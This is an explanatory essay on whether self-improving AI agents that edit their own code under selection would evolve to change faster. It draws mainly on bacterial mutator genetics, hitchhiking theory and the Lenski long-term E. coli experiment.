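# Would self-modifying AI systems evolve to raise their own rate of change?

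## What it means for a rate of change to evolve

Self-improving AI agents are programs that edit their own instructions, tools or code, test the edited version, and build on the versions that score best. The most concrete form changes only the software around the core language model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports fewer than ten new papers in the field per quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Engineers often describe these systems in evolutionary terms, with lineages, mutations and fitness. In bacteria, the mutation rate itself evolves, and it has sometimes risen sharply. It is not yet known whether a program that rewrites itself under selection would likewise come to rewrite itself faster, and the reasons for expecting one answer or another come mostly from population genetics.

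Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. George Price reduced the bookkeeping to one line in 1972. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version for separate generations. Let z be any measurable trait and f an individual's fitness, meaning the rate at which it reproduces. From one generation to the next,

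change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average of (offspring's z − parent's z)

where the last average gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The covariance is the work of selection: if individuals with a high z reproduce more, average z goes up. The other term holds whatever mutation does. With fitness itself in the place of z, the covariance turns into the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower average fitness. Mutation can, and usually does, because most mutations that have any effect do harm.

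### When the mutation rate is itself heritable

The trait z can also be the mutation rate. Genes encode the enzymes that copy a cell's DNA and the enzymes that correct the copy. If one of those genes is damaged, every later copy contains more errors, both in the carrier and in all descendants that inherit the damage. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* (Saeidi, Sella and colleagues, 2026) discusses a father with two faulty copies of the repair gene *XPC*, whose offspring inherited about 6.5 times as many new mutations as expected from the parents' ages. The faulty gene is a mutator, which is a heritable variant that raises its carrier's mutation rate, while a variant that lowers the rate is called an antimutator.

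Programmers have built the same arrangement into some evolutionary algorithms, in which each candidate solution carries its own mutation rate and passes a slightly altered copy to its offspring. *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods* points out that someone still has to choose how fast the mutation rate itself mutates.

A mutator usually gives its carrier no immediate benefit. In Price's equation, the covariance between mutation rate and fitness starts near zero and changes only after carriers acquire mutations that help or harm them. Biologists call this second-order selection, meaning selection on a trait through its effect on later changes rather than on present performance. Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, considers it the weaker kind because it works only under restrictive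 conditions. Mutations are rare, often fewer than one per genome per round of copying, so selection has nothing to act on in most carriers. The same difficulty applies to evolvability in general, which is a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

Mutators still spread, by hitchhiking. Suppose bacteria enter an environment they are poorly adapted to, and one cell with a mutator acquires a mutation that lets it grow faster. Its descendants take over, and they all inherit the mutator too, although the mutator's only contribution to their growth was producing that mutation.

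Hitchhiking depends on linkage, the tendency of two heritable parts to be passed on together. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* describes the twelve *Escherichia coli* populations of the Lenski long-term experiment as strictly asexual. Linkage in these populations is complete, because each cell passes on its whole genome or none of it. Biologists who agree that mutators hitchhiked in such populations still dispute the much stronger claim that selection sometimes tunes a mutation rate to a useful level.

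Recombination, the mixing of heritable parts from different lineages, breaks the linkage between a mutator and the mutations it causes. When human genes reshuffle freely, a new mutation stays with the mutator that caused it for only two generations on average. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) introduced a mutator with a sixtyfold effect into sexual and asexual populations. It rose in all ten asexual populations of cells with two copies of each gene and declined in all the sexual populations. This contrast fits the theory, but the mutator also declined in asexual populations of cells with a single copy of each gene, and its immediate harm to fitness was enough by itself to explain its decline in the sexual populations.

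That disadvantage is probably mutation load, the loss of average fitness caused by harmful mutations. Saeidi and colleagues' model can be used to estimate it. They assume that 8 per cent of the human genome is under strong selection, and that a harmful mutation there reduces its carrier's fitness by 0.05 per cent. A mutator that adds ten mutations a generation then adds 0.8 harmful ones. Each stays linked to the mutator for about two generations, so a typical copy of the mutator is linked to 1.6 extra harmful mutations, which reduce fitness by about 0.08 per cent. This reduction is small, but it is enough to keep a mutator rare in a large population.

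Without recombination, a mutator stays linked to the mutations it causes, both harmful and beneficial. The harm takes many generations to build up, and a strongly beneficial mutation can carry the mutator through the whole population before then, as *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* explains. Once the population has adapted and few improvements remain, selection acts against the high mutation rate because the harmful mutations are still linked to the mutator.

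### The self-improvement loop

Chen and colleagues use "harness" for everything around a language model that makes it an agent: its standing instructions, tools, memory, and the code that decides what runs when. An "evaluator" is whatever measures the quality of a candidate, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a person.

1. Pick a parent version from the archive, the store of earlier agent versions. In *Hyperagents* (2026) a version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
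2. Let the parent propose an edit to itself. It typically receives records of earlier runs, looks for weaknesses, and writes a code change that the loop applies to a copy.
3. Test the child on a set of tasks and compute its score, often a plain average.
4. Store the child or discard it. Some loops store every child they evaluate, and others keep only those that pass a check.
5. Repeat, with the new version now among the possible parents.

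*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) formally describes such an archive as a tree in which the initial agent is the root, each edit is a branch, and older versions remain available as parents no matter how many newer ones exist. The best-known example is the system Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The files that a child inherits serve as its genome. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's source code as its genotype and its test results as its phenotype, the observable outcome that selection acts on. The editing step is the mutation process. Selection happens twice, first when a check admits or rejects a child and again when a rule picks parents.

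A rate of self-change can evolve only if something that affects it is inherited. A bacterium's genome encodes the enzymes that copy it, so its error rate is heritable almost by necessity. In a self-improvement loop, however, the language model that writes the edits may sit outside the inherited files, along with the rules for testing and storing. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the editable files, called the "genome", include the editing agent's prompt and procedure. A version could therefore pass on an instruction to make bolder edits, which would be a mutator in the full sense. If engineers prevent the system from changing its editing instructions, this kind of mutator cannot arise.

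Heredity and selection can also operate outside a laboratory loop. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count memories, tools, policies and adapters (small sets of add-on weights) as heritable material. They count engagement and market performance, along with benchmarks, as sources of selection. If users copy a deployed agent because they like it, the agent is under selection even if no one designed a selection loop.

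### Four meanings of "rate of change"

The number of errors made each time a bacterium's genome is copied almost fully describes its rate of change. For software, "rate of change" can mean at least four things, and most disagreements about whether it will rise get muddled unless people say which one they mean.

*Frequency of edits* is how often a generation ends with a version that differs from its parent. It can be zero for long stretches. The ELITE algorithm in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) generates several candidate edits in every generation, and if none passes its checks, the next generation is identical to the last.

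*Size of edits* is how much a child differs from its parent. *Infinity Machine* allows one edit at a time, touching at most twelve files. File count is a crude measure of size, since changing one line in a central prompt can alter behaviour more than adding a new tool spread over ten files.

The *share of the system open to editing* is how much of itself an agent may alter. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent may revise any part of its own code repository, but not the loop that runs the agent. *Hyperagents* goes further than many designs by also making the part that proposes edits editable.

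*Search effort* is the number of candidate changes the loop tries before it keeps one. In ELITE, whoever starts the run sets this number, so it cannot evolve, however strong the selection.

An answer for one of these need not hold for another. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, separate two of them in a mathematical model. An agent has a gap between its present behaviour and the best possible behaviour. Each generation it produces n variants, and each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere between zero and a ceiling ρ that they call the variant's reach. An evaluator keeps the best one. The largest of n random draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so the chosen variant closes ρ·n/(n + 1) of the gap on average. With ρ at 0.5, a single variant closes an average of 25 per cent of the gap and the best of ten closes about 45 per cent. At that reach,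 adding variants can never raise the average above 50 per cent, whereas doubling the reach doubles the average for any n. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, which add a little inherited learning in each generation, going from one variant to ten shortened the time to close 99 per cent of the initial gap from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

The model's variants never make the agent worse, so it contains no mutation load. Including harmful edits would make the four senses of rate of change differ more. A harmful edit that reaches the next generation lowers the lineage's performance, much as a harmful mutation does, but one that fails its test uses some computing time and leaves no descendants. The main biological reason for low mutation rates therefore applies to edits that a loop keeps and hardly at all to edits that it only tries. For example, an agent with a good test suite might go from trying five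 edits to trying a hundred, and keep one small one. Its search effort would rise twentyfold while its lineage changed less than before.

Selection could make edits larger but less frequent in the same run on what biologists call a rugged landscape, a set of possible designs in which small edits can reach better ones only through worse ones. For example, replacing an agent's memory system may take changes in six places, any one of which breaks the program on its own. A loop that tests each small edit separately will reject all six, however often it tries, but a single edit that makes all six changes together can pass.

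Widening the share of files an agent can edit has no effect until the agent edits the newly opened ones, which it may never do. But that share determines which of the other rates can become heritable.

### The competing answers

There are five proposed answers, and more than one could be right because each concerns a different sense of "evolve." If *rates rise*, because mutators hitchhike on the beneficial changes they produce, then versions that edit more often or more heavily should be overrepresented among the ancestors of the best agents, especially early in a run or just after the tasks change. If *rates fall*, edits should become rarer and smaller as scores level off. This answer is supported by the reduction principle. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* states that in large, randomly mating populations at equilibrium in a constant environment,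 only the lowest possible mutation rate is safe from invasion by a rival. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, adds that a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero. If *change concentrates in some places*, a few files should receive most of the edits while the rest stay the same, and the total rate could rise or fall. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a similar result in bacteria that Barnett and colleagues forced to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. The bacteria evolved a short DNA repeat that made one regulatory gene very easy to mutate. Harris represents the view that *the biological rules do not carry over*, since AI systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents, and people decide which descendants get computing power. If so, rate and success should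 have no dependable relation across systems, and any pattern would depend on the particular programs and evaluators. Finally, *a foresighted agent may decide for itself*, as in Lo and Zhao's model, where the agent weighs the benefit of further candidates against their cost. In that case, the rate should shift within a single lineage when experiments become cheaper or problems harder, before selection has had any variants to choose between.

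## The case that selection raises a mutation rate

In a large population of bacteria that never exchange genes, a mutator can spread through all of it by hitchhiking, even though most of the mutations it causes are not beneficial.

1. A mutator appears in one cell, and that cell's descendants acquire mutations of every kind more often, say 100 times as often.
2. Most of these mutations have no effect or do harm, so the mutator's lineage tends to shrink.
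3. Sooner or later, some cell in the population acquires a beneficial mutation. Most beneficial mutations disappear by bad luck while only a few cells carry them. One that survives this early stage spreads until every cell has it, which biologists call a sweep.
4. If the sweep starts in the mutator's lineage, the mutator reaches every cell too. If the sweep starts anywhere else, the mutator disappears.

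Harmful mutations vastly outnumber beneficial ones, so it might seem that selection should still oppose the mutator. Wylie, Ghim and colleagues, in *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations*, explain why it often does not by comparing what each kind of mutation is worth. A harmful mutation costs the lineage one individual, which would almost certainly have left no lasting descendants anyway. A beneficial mutation that sweeps gains the lineage the entire population. Selection therefore favours a mutator when

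N × π × U_b > U_d

where N is the population size, U_b and U_d are the rates of beneficial and harmful mutations, and π is the chance that a single beneficial mutation survives its early stage and sweeps. In a population of ten million, with a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent, π is about 0.1 in their model. One beneficial mutation then outweighs a million harmful ones.

Their fuller derivation gives almost the same answer. Selection favours a mutator once the beneficial share of its mutations exceeds 1/(1 + Ns), where N is the population size and s is the benefit of one such mutation. For simulated populations of 5,000 and a benefit of 1/120, this threshold is about 2.3 per cent. Selection in the simulations switched from opposing mutators to favouring them at that threshold, provided mutation was slow compared with selection.

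"Favours" here means only that the mutator is more likely to take over than a neutral variant, one with no effect on anything. A neutral variant that starts as one cell in ten million has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking over. A mutator with a one-in-100,000 chance is a hundred times more likely to take over, but it still nearly always disappears.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cells is a mutator, with a mutation rate 100 times the ordinary one, and that beneficial mutations are rare enough for each to finish its sweep before the next begins. If there were no harmful mutations, each mutator cell would be 100 times as likely as an ordinary cell to start the next sweep. The mutators together would have about a 1 per cent chance of starting it.

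Harmful mutations lower that chance. *Evolution of the genomic mutation rate* (Sniegowski and Gerrish, 2008) cites an estimate by Lynch and Kibota that they occur at least 0.0002 times per genome per generation in *E. coli*. A hundredfold mutator has 99 × 0.0002, or about 0.02, more harmful mutations per genome per generation. Lynch shows in a set of lecture slides that in an asexual population, fitness eventually falls by a fraction equal to this extra rate, however severe each mutation is. If each harmful mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s_d, selection takes about 1/s_d generations to remove it, so the average mutator cell comes to carry 0.02/s_d extra mutations. Multiplying by s_d gives a total fitness loss of about 2 per cent.

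A mutator cell that acquires a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage has a net advantage of only about 8 per cent, so its chance of surviving the early stage is a fifth lower. The mutator's chance of spreading through the population in the next sweep is then about 0.8 per cent, some 80 times the 0.01 per cent chance of a neutral variant at the same frequency.

That figure assumes that the next sweep comes soon. While the population waits, the load keeps shrinking the mutator's lineage. Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, treat extra harmful mutations as a direct cost to the carrier, and the formulas in their supplement combine to give

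chance relative to a neutral variant = r(1 − L/s_b) / (1 + L × T)

where r is the factor by which the mutator multiplies mutations, L is its extra load, s_b is the benefit of the sweeping mutation, and T is the average wait for the next sweep in generations. With an average wait of 50 generations, the advantage in the example falls from 80-fold to 40-fold. At 500 generations it is about sevenfold, and at 4,000 it has vanished.

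If the beneficial mutation instead raises reproduction by 1.5 per cent, the mutator's load of 2 per cent is larger than the benefit. A mutator cell that acquires the mutation still reproduces about 0.5 per cent more slowly than an ordinary cell without it, so the mutator cannot sweep, no matter how many such mutations it produces. A milder mutator that multiplies the mutation rate by ten could sweep, because its load is only 0.18 per cent. If the wait for a beneficial mutation is short, its chance of doing so is almost nine times that of a neutral variant. The size of the available improvements therefore limits how strong a mutator can be and still hitchhike.

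The conclusion about the 1.5 per cent mutation assumes that the load builds up quickly, but mild harmful mutations build it up slowly. A mutation that raises fitness by 1.5 per cent takes about 1,600 generations to sweep through ten million cells. If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, the full load is present long before then. If each lowers it by 0.01 per cent, the mutator has only about 15 per cent of its eventual load by the end of the sweep. That load lowers its fitness by 0.3 per cent, so the sweep can succeed. The population then has a high mutation rate, and most of the resulting fitness loss is still to come.

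### When many improvements compete at once

Large microbial populations usually contain several beneficial mutations at the same time, in different lineages. Without recombination, these mutations cannot combine in one cell, so most of the lineages must eventually be outcompeted. This competition is known as clonal interference. In 2016, Benjamin Good and Michael Desai worked out that a mutator gains more under clonal interference than it would if beneficial mutations spread through the population one at a time. The population as a whole benefits less from each further increase in the mutation rate, because it already produces more beneficial mutations than it can keep.

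The reason is that one beneficial mutation is no longer enough to take over. A successful lineage has to start among the fittest cells and then acquire several more beneficial mutations while its rivals acquire theirs. At each round, a mutator that multiplies mutations by r is r times as likely to produce the next one in time. Over q rounds that advantage compounds to r multiplied by itself q times. The load compounds as well, because the mutator's lineage shrinks between rounds. Putting the two together gives approximately

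chance relative to a neutral variant ≈ [r × e^(−U_d(r − 1)τ)]^q

Here U_d is the ordinary rate of harmful mutations per genome per generation. The symbol τ stands for the average number of generations that the fittest group needs to establish its next beneficial mutation, and q for the number of beneficial mutations by which that group is ahead of the average cell. Selection favours the mutator when the quantity in square brackets exceeds 1, which is the same as

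U_d(r − 1)τ < ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the numbers from the worked example, the condition holds if τ is below about 230 generations. If τ is 50 and q is 2, the mutator does about 1,400 times as well as a neutral variant, compared with 40 times for isolated sweeps with the same wait. If τ is 300, it does only 0.07 times as well, although with isolated sweeps it would still have had a more than tenfold advantage. Competition therefore makes good conditions for a mutator much better, but it also makes them harder to meet.

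For a variant that changes the mutation rate only slightly, the condition reduces to U_d × τ < 1. Selection raises the rate when this product is below 1 and lowers it when it is above 1, so the rate settles where U_d equals 1/τ. If the fittest group needs 100 generations for each new improvement (τ = 100), the stable rate is 0.01 harmful mutations per generation, fifty times the estimate for ordinary *E. coli*. Larger benefits shorten τ and raise the stable rate considerably, while population size has only a weak effect.

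The mutation rate can overshoot the stable value. If it starts at a hundredth of that value, the condition holds for mutators that raise it by up to about 650-fold, and the strongest of these would take it to more than six times the stable value. Selection would then immediately favour antimutators, even if the environment had not changed. A fall in the rate after a rise therefore does not prove that improvements have run out.

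Good and Desai also found that the stable rate can be lower than the rate at which the population would adapt fastest. A mutator competes with its neighbours over a few rounds of mutation, and its later effects on the population do not influence whether it spreads. This counts against the idea that selection tunes mutation rates to a level useful for the population, even in a theory that gives mutators large advantages. However, the theory assumes that harmful mutations reduce fitness enough for selection to remove their carriers promptly, the same assumption that ruled out the sweep at 1.5 per cent.

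A genetic mutator raises the mutation rate. Ferrare and Good extended the theory to variants that increase the benefit of each beneficial mutation, and found that large populations select for these more efficiently than for mutators. Even a modest increase in the typical benefit often outweighs a tenfold difference in the mutation rate. A lineage with larger beneficial mutations gains more fitness from each one, and if they are large enough, a single mutation secures its success. For self-modifying software, this suggests that an inherited instruction that makes good edits better could spread more readily than one that makes all edits more frequent. A variant's immediate benefit can also override both effects. In their model, a variant that makes all further improvement impossible can still spread if its own benefit is about 0.4 times the fitness lead of the fittest cells over the average.

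### Whether a mutator must first be common

For decades, experiments seemed to show that selection favours mutators only when they are already numerous. In 1983 Chao and Cox mixed mutator and ordinary *E. coli* at various ratios. The mutators took over if they started above a critical frequency and declined if they started below it. Later experiments with *E. coli* and yeast found the same pattern. The usual explanation was that mutators have to produce a successful beneficial mutation before the ordinary cells do, and a small group of mutators is too slow. If that is right, it is a serious problem for the hitchhiking argument, because every new mutator starts as a single cell, and selection would oppose it when it first appears.

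Wylie and colleagues treated the race as the lottery in the worked example, wrote it as a formula, and compared the formula with simulations. The formula depends only on the mutators' frequency and the two mutation rates, so it predicts that a tenfold larger population with the same frequency of mutators won't change their chance of winning. In the simulations their chance rose, as it would if each mutator cell had its own fixed, independent chance of success. Beneficial mutations in ordinary cells usually interfered with the mutators less than the formula implies.

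In *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, Raynes and Weinreich (2019) simulated populations of ten million cells, including mutators with a mutation rate 100 times the normal one. They used rates of 0.0001 harmful and 0.000001 beneficial mutations per genome per generation, and each mutation changed fitness by 10 per cent. Single runs looked like the experiments, with mutators dying out when they started rare and succeeding when they started common. But when the results were averaged over at least 100,000 runs per starting frequency, the mutators' frequency first fell, as harmful mutations accumulated, and then rose above its starting value, whatever that value was.

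They argue that the mutator should be compared with a neutral variant, whose chance of taking over equals its starting frequency. By that standard, selection favoured the mutator at every starting frequency. A single mutator cell had a 0.00056 chance of taking over, 5,600 times the neutral value, and the chance per cell was the same at all starting frequencies. If each cell independently has a chance p, the chance that at least one of n cells succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the following values.

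| Mutator cells at the start | Share of the population | Chance that the mutator takes over | Chance for a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.056% | 0.00001% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.4% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 43% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

An experimenter with two or three flasks at each starting ratio would probably see the mutator lose every time at 1 in 100,000 and win every time at 1 in 1,000, and would infer a threshold in between. The experiments that reported a threshold used only a few populations per starting frequency. Raynes and Weinreich found the same apparent threshold for an ordinary mutation with a direct benefit of 1 per cent, which is beneficial even when rare. A variant that they programmed to be harmful when rare and beneficial when common still had a threshold when the results were averaged across populations.

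This reinterpretation is based on simulations, and a decisive laboratory test would need many more replicates, but it is convincing because it reproduces the observed threshold without any dependence on frequency. The simulations also illustrate the effect of clonal interference. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the mutator's chance of success is 43 per cent, against 0.8 per cent in the worked example. The harmful mutation rate is half that in the worked example, but this explains little of the gap. About ten new beneficial mutations arise in these populations every generation, so the mutator benefits from several rounds of competition.

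### Why the rate might rise more easily than it falls

Hitchhiking can raise a mutation rate, but antimutators should be able to lower it again because they reduce the load of harmful mutations. The University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* sets out two reasons Gerrish and Sniegowski give for expecting more rises than falls. One is that mutations that raise the rate are more common. Almost any damage to a repair gene raises it, while lowering it usually takes a mutation that restores a lost function, compensates for it, or improves a system that already works well. Random breakage would push the rate upwards even if mutators and antimutators were equally fit, so this part of the bias does not depend on selection. Whether it applies outside biology depends on how the mechanism that makes changes can itself be changed. A set of editing instructions, for example, may be as easy to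 make more cautious as to make bolder.

Their other reason is that a mutator gains an advantage as soon as it acquires a beneficial mutation, while an antimutator's advantage builds slowly. An antimutator usually appears in a cell that already carries as many harmful mutations as the rest of the population, so it starts no fitter than its neighbours and gains ground only as its descendants accumulate fewer new ones. Suppose an antimutator completely reverses the hundredfold increase from the worked example, and each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.01 per cent. After 1,000 generations, its lineage is only about 0.2 per cent fitter than the mutators around it. During that time, further mutators may have hitchhiked on mutations that raise fitness by 10 per cent.

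### Whether it could rise until the population fails

Sniegowski and Gerrish extended the argument to populations that acquire more than one mutator. Many genes affect the mutation rate, so a population with one mutator can acquire another, and their effects multiply. If rises are frequent and falls are rare, the rate keeps climbing and eventually passes the level that the population can survive, which they called the mutation rate catastrophe. Sniegowski (2017) attributes the idea of an upward bias to Andre and Godelle in 2006, the delayed harm to Johnson in 1999, and the threat to survival to work that Gerrish led in 2007.

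A high enough mutation rate is certainly fatal. Suppose that each cell would divide into two if there were no mutations. Once the load has fully built up, harmful mutations reduce this to 2 × e^(−U_d) descendants per cell. That is less than one when U_d exceeds 0.69, so even the largest population dies out unless beneficial mutations slow or prevent the decline. *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski, 2012) derives two other limits for asexual populations. Above one, the population becomes less fit over time even though beneficial mutations keep appearing. Above the other, mutation wears away even the fittest lineages faster than selection can spread them.

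Researchers disagree about whether selection would take a population that far. Sniegowski and Gerrish tested this in simulations where every individual could inherit changes in both fitness and mutation rate. By default, they used 10,000 individuals and made mutators ten times as common as antimutators among new mutations. Fitness rose to a peak and then collapsed while the mutation rate kept climbing. They reported that extinction follows when mutators arise more often than antimutators and harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones, as long as some beneficial mutations exist. Mutators in this model spread by hitchhiking on beneficial mutations, so the process that raises fitness also leads to extinction. They attribute the collapse to selection acting on present fitness, while most of the load from harmful mutations arrives later.

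They also had early laboratory evidence from an *E. coli* strain they built with two mutator defects, which together raised its mutation rate about 4,000-fold and its harmful mutation rate to an estimated 0.8 or more. All six populations of this strain died out between days 93 and 98, after roughly 1,800 generations, while all the populations with a single defect survived. Preliminary measurements suggested that fitness in the six populations had risen sharply at first. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a population can improve for a long time at a mutation rate that later kills it. It does not show that selection produces such a rate, because the experimenters put both defects in at the start. In separate preliminary work, a strain with two defects displaced a strain with one, which is a single step of the proposed ratchet.

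Andre and Godelle, whose own theory supports the upward bias, doubted that it would end in extinction. They expected the growing load of harmful mutations and clonal interference to stop the rise. Gerrish's group answered that extinction was by far the most common outcome in its simulations. Good and Desai's theory supports the doubts about extinction, since it predicts a stable mutation rate. The two models make different assumptions about new variants. Good and Desai calculate the fate of each mutator separately and find the rate at which selection favours neither mutators nor antimutators. The Gerrish group's simulations add a steady surplus of new mutators, most of which raise the rate by only a few per cent. At the default starting rate, such a mutator adds a load of about 0.03 per cent, so selection opposes it only weakly. These simulations also start with 0.01 harmful mutations per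 individual per generation, fifty times the estimate for ordinary *E. coli*, so their results may not apply to populations that start with much lower rates.

A further objection is that pressure to lower the rate grows as the rate rises. In *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, James and Jain (2016) found that a rare cell with a normal mutation rate is more likely to take over a large population of mutators when the mutators' harmful mutation rate is higher. This would slow further increases in the rate. But in *Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators*, Jain and James (2017) showed that when there are no beneficial mutations, the chance rises only up to a point and then falls exponentially. A likely reason is that at very high rates almost every cell already carries harmful mutations, which a cell keeps even if it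 stops acquiring new ones. The pressure to lower the rate would then be effective at moderate rates but fail at extreme ones, where a population would need it most.

Recombination could stop the process much earlier. Galeota-Sprung, in *The Evolution of Genetic Systems*, found that mutators spread less well in experimental bacteria that exchange DNA through conjugation, a direct transfer from cell to cell. Gerrish's group left open how much recombination is needed to prevent extinction. The group also asked whether the copying machinery might be too fragile for the ratchet to run to completion, since a cell with too many defects in it may be unable to reproduce.

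Sniegowski and Gerrish recognized that their argument implies most organisms should already be extinct, since most have to adapt now and then and the argument says adaptation ends in extinction. They put the word "conclusion" in quotation marks when they presented this. The ratchet also works only if antimutators are much rarer than mutators in practice. *Evolutionary Instability Of Genomic Mutation Rate In Rapidly Adapting Asexual Mutator Escherichia Coli Populations* (2018), a doctoral thesis, tested this directly by putting bacteria that were already mutators under lethal selection in one experiment and gentler selection in another. Further mutators arose, as the hypothesis predicts, but so did antimutators.

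## What happened to mutation rates in evolving bacteria and yeast

Researchers can test hitchhiking by putting mutators and ordinary cells in the same vessel and counting both over many generations. *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli* (Chao and Cox, 1983) reports eleven such experiments. The mutators had a defect in *mutT*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down a damaged DNA building block before it causes copying errors. The cells grew in chemostats, vessels where fresh medium flows in as fast as old culture flows out. Each vessel held about 12 billion cells, which divided every 2.4 hours and competed for limited glucose.

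The starting mixtures ranged from roughly equal numbers of mutators and ordinary cells to about one mutator per million ordinary cells. Mutators rose in all seven vessels that began with more than 7 mutators per 100,000 ordinary cells and declined in all four that began with fewer. The ratio stayed nearly flat at first, for about 60 generations where the mutators later rose and about 85 where they later declined. If the *mutT* defect itself had made cells grow faster, the mutators would have gained from the start. When the ratio did change, the winning side's growth advantage was about 0.16 per generation, whether mutators or ordinary cells were winning. The mutators therefore seem to have acquired the same improvements as the ordinary cells, but more often.

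Chao and Cox used the delay to estimate how common improved cells were at the start. Improved cells had an advantage of about 0.21 per generation over their unimproved relatives, so the ratio of improved to unimproved cells grew about 300,000-fold in 60 generations. About one mutator in 300,000 must therefore have had the improvement when the competition began, compared with one ordinary cell in 50 million. A group of fewer than 300,000 mutators, or 1 in 40,000 of the cells in the vessel, would probably include no improved cells. The observed cut-off was within a factor of three of that figure. This agreement fits Raynes and Weinreich's view that small groups of mutators usually fail only because they are small.

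If the same numbers hold, mutators could take over in stages. Suppose there is 1 mutator per 1,000 ordinary cells at the start, and some cells in both groups have an improvement. The improvement is nearly 200 times as common among the mutators, so once the cells that have it replace the rest, there is about one mutator for every five ordinary cells. After a second such improvement spreads, there are about 40 mutators for every ordinary cell.

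### Mutators in Lenski's long-term populations

Chao and Cox added the mutators themselves, and wild mutators were rare (4 of 110 isolates in one survey they cite and 1 of 408 in another), so it was unclear whether mutators would arise and spread unaided. The Lenski experiment, which began twelve *E. coli* populations from one clone in 1988, showed that they can. In 1997 Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported that three of the twelve populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's. Sniegowski (2017) dates the changes to about generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By 50,000 generations, six of the twelve were mutators.

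Later sequencing of samples from whole populations showed which DNA repair genes were damaged and when the damage first appeared. The table is based on *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. The population names refer to a harmless genetic marker.

| Population | Damaged repair gene and generation of first appearance | Later change in the rate of point mutations |
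|---|---|---|
| Ara+6 | *mutS*, 1,250 (in a lineage that later died out); *mutT*, 4,750 | Fell |
| Ara−2 | *mutL*, 2,250 | Fell to about the ancestral level |
| Ara+3 | *mutS*, 2,750 | Fell |
| Ara−4 | *mutL*, 7,250 | No clear fall |
| Ara−1 | *mutT*, 26,250 | Fell by about half |
| Ara−3 | *mutS*, 34,750 | No clear fall |

These are rates of point mutations, which change a single DNA letter. Three of the other six populations evolved a high rate of insertions by transposons, stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves to new places. So at least one kind of mutation became much more frequent in nine of the twelve populations.

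*Changing Mutation Rates*, the long-term experiment's own account, explains why mutators took thousands of generations to spread and did so at such different times. The ancestor had only about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation. Even a mutator with 100 times that rate leaves about 95 per cent of its offspring without a new point mutation, and harmful mutations lower its average fitness by about 1 per cent. Damage to any of a dozen or so large genes creates a mutator, so new ones keep appearing while selection keeps removing them. As a result, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 cells are mutators at any time. If 1 in 2,000 cells are mutators, they have about a 5 per cent chance of producing the next beneficial mutation to sweep through the population. After 14 sweeps, the chance that a mutator has produced at least one is slightly better than even.

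Mutators, strains with a raised mutation rate, are hard to displace once they become common. Those that mutate 100 times faster than normal have an even chance of producing the next beneficial mutation to spread through the population when they make up 1 per cent of it. At 50 per cent, the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour.

This account assumes that the mutators hitchhiked and gave no direct benefit. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* tested that assumption in a different *E. coli* population, where a defect in the repair gene *mutH* and four other mutations had become common together by generation 5,802. The researchers added each of the five mutations separately to a strain with none of them, removed each separately from a strain with all five, and measured how fast the ten resulting strains grew. They concluded that the *mutH* defect had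 spread because of at least one of the other four mutations.

### After the rise

*Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load* (Wielgoss and colleagues, 2013) follows one of the six mutator populations, Ara−1, after its mutation rate rose. Two lineages independently acquired mutations in another repair gene, *mutY*, and displaced the original mutator. The new mutations cut the mutation rate by about half and the genetic load from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, but the population was still a strong mutator.

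The fall probably stopped halfway because the population was still improving. A lineage that halves a hundredfold mutation rate cuts its load from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent and still produces beneficial mutations 50 times as often as the ancestor. Returning to the ancestral rate would remove the other 0.5 per cent but also nearly all of that supply of beneficial mutations. Even the full load mattered little while the available improvements were large, but as they became smaller, a reduction of 0.5 per cent was enough to decide which lineage won.

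In Ara−2, the mutation rate did return to about the ancestral level. The gene *mutL* contains a six-letter sequence repeated three times, and a fourth copy had disabled the gene. Cells gain and lose copies of such repeats fairly often, so a mutation that removed the extra copy and restored the gene could easily arise. The restored gene took over at about generation 42,250, roughly 40,000 generations after the defect appeared.

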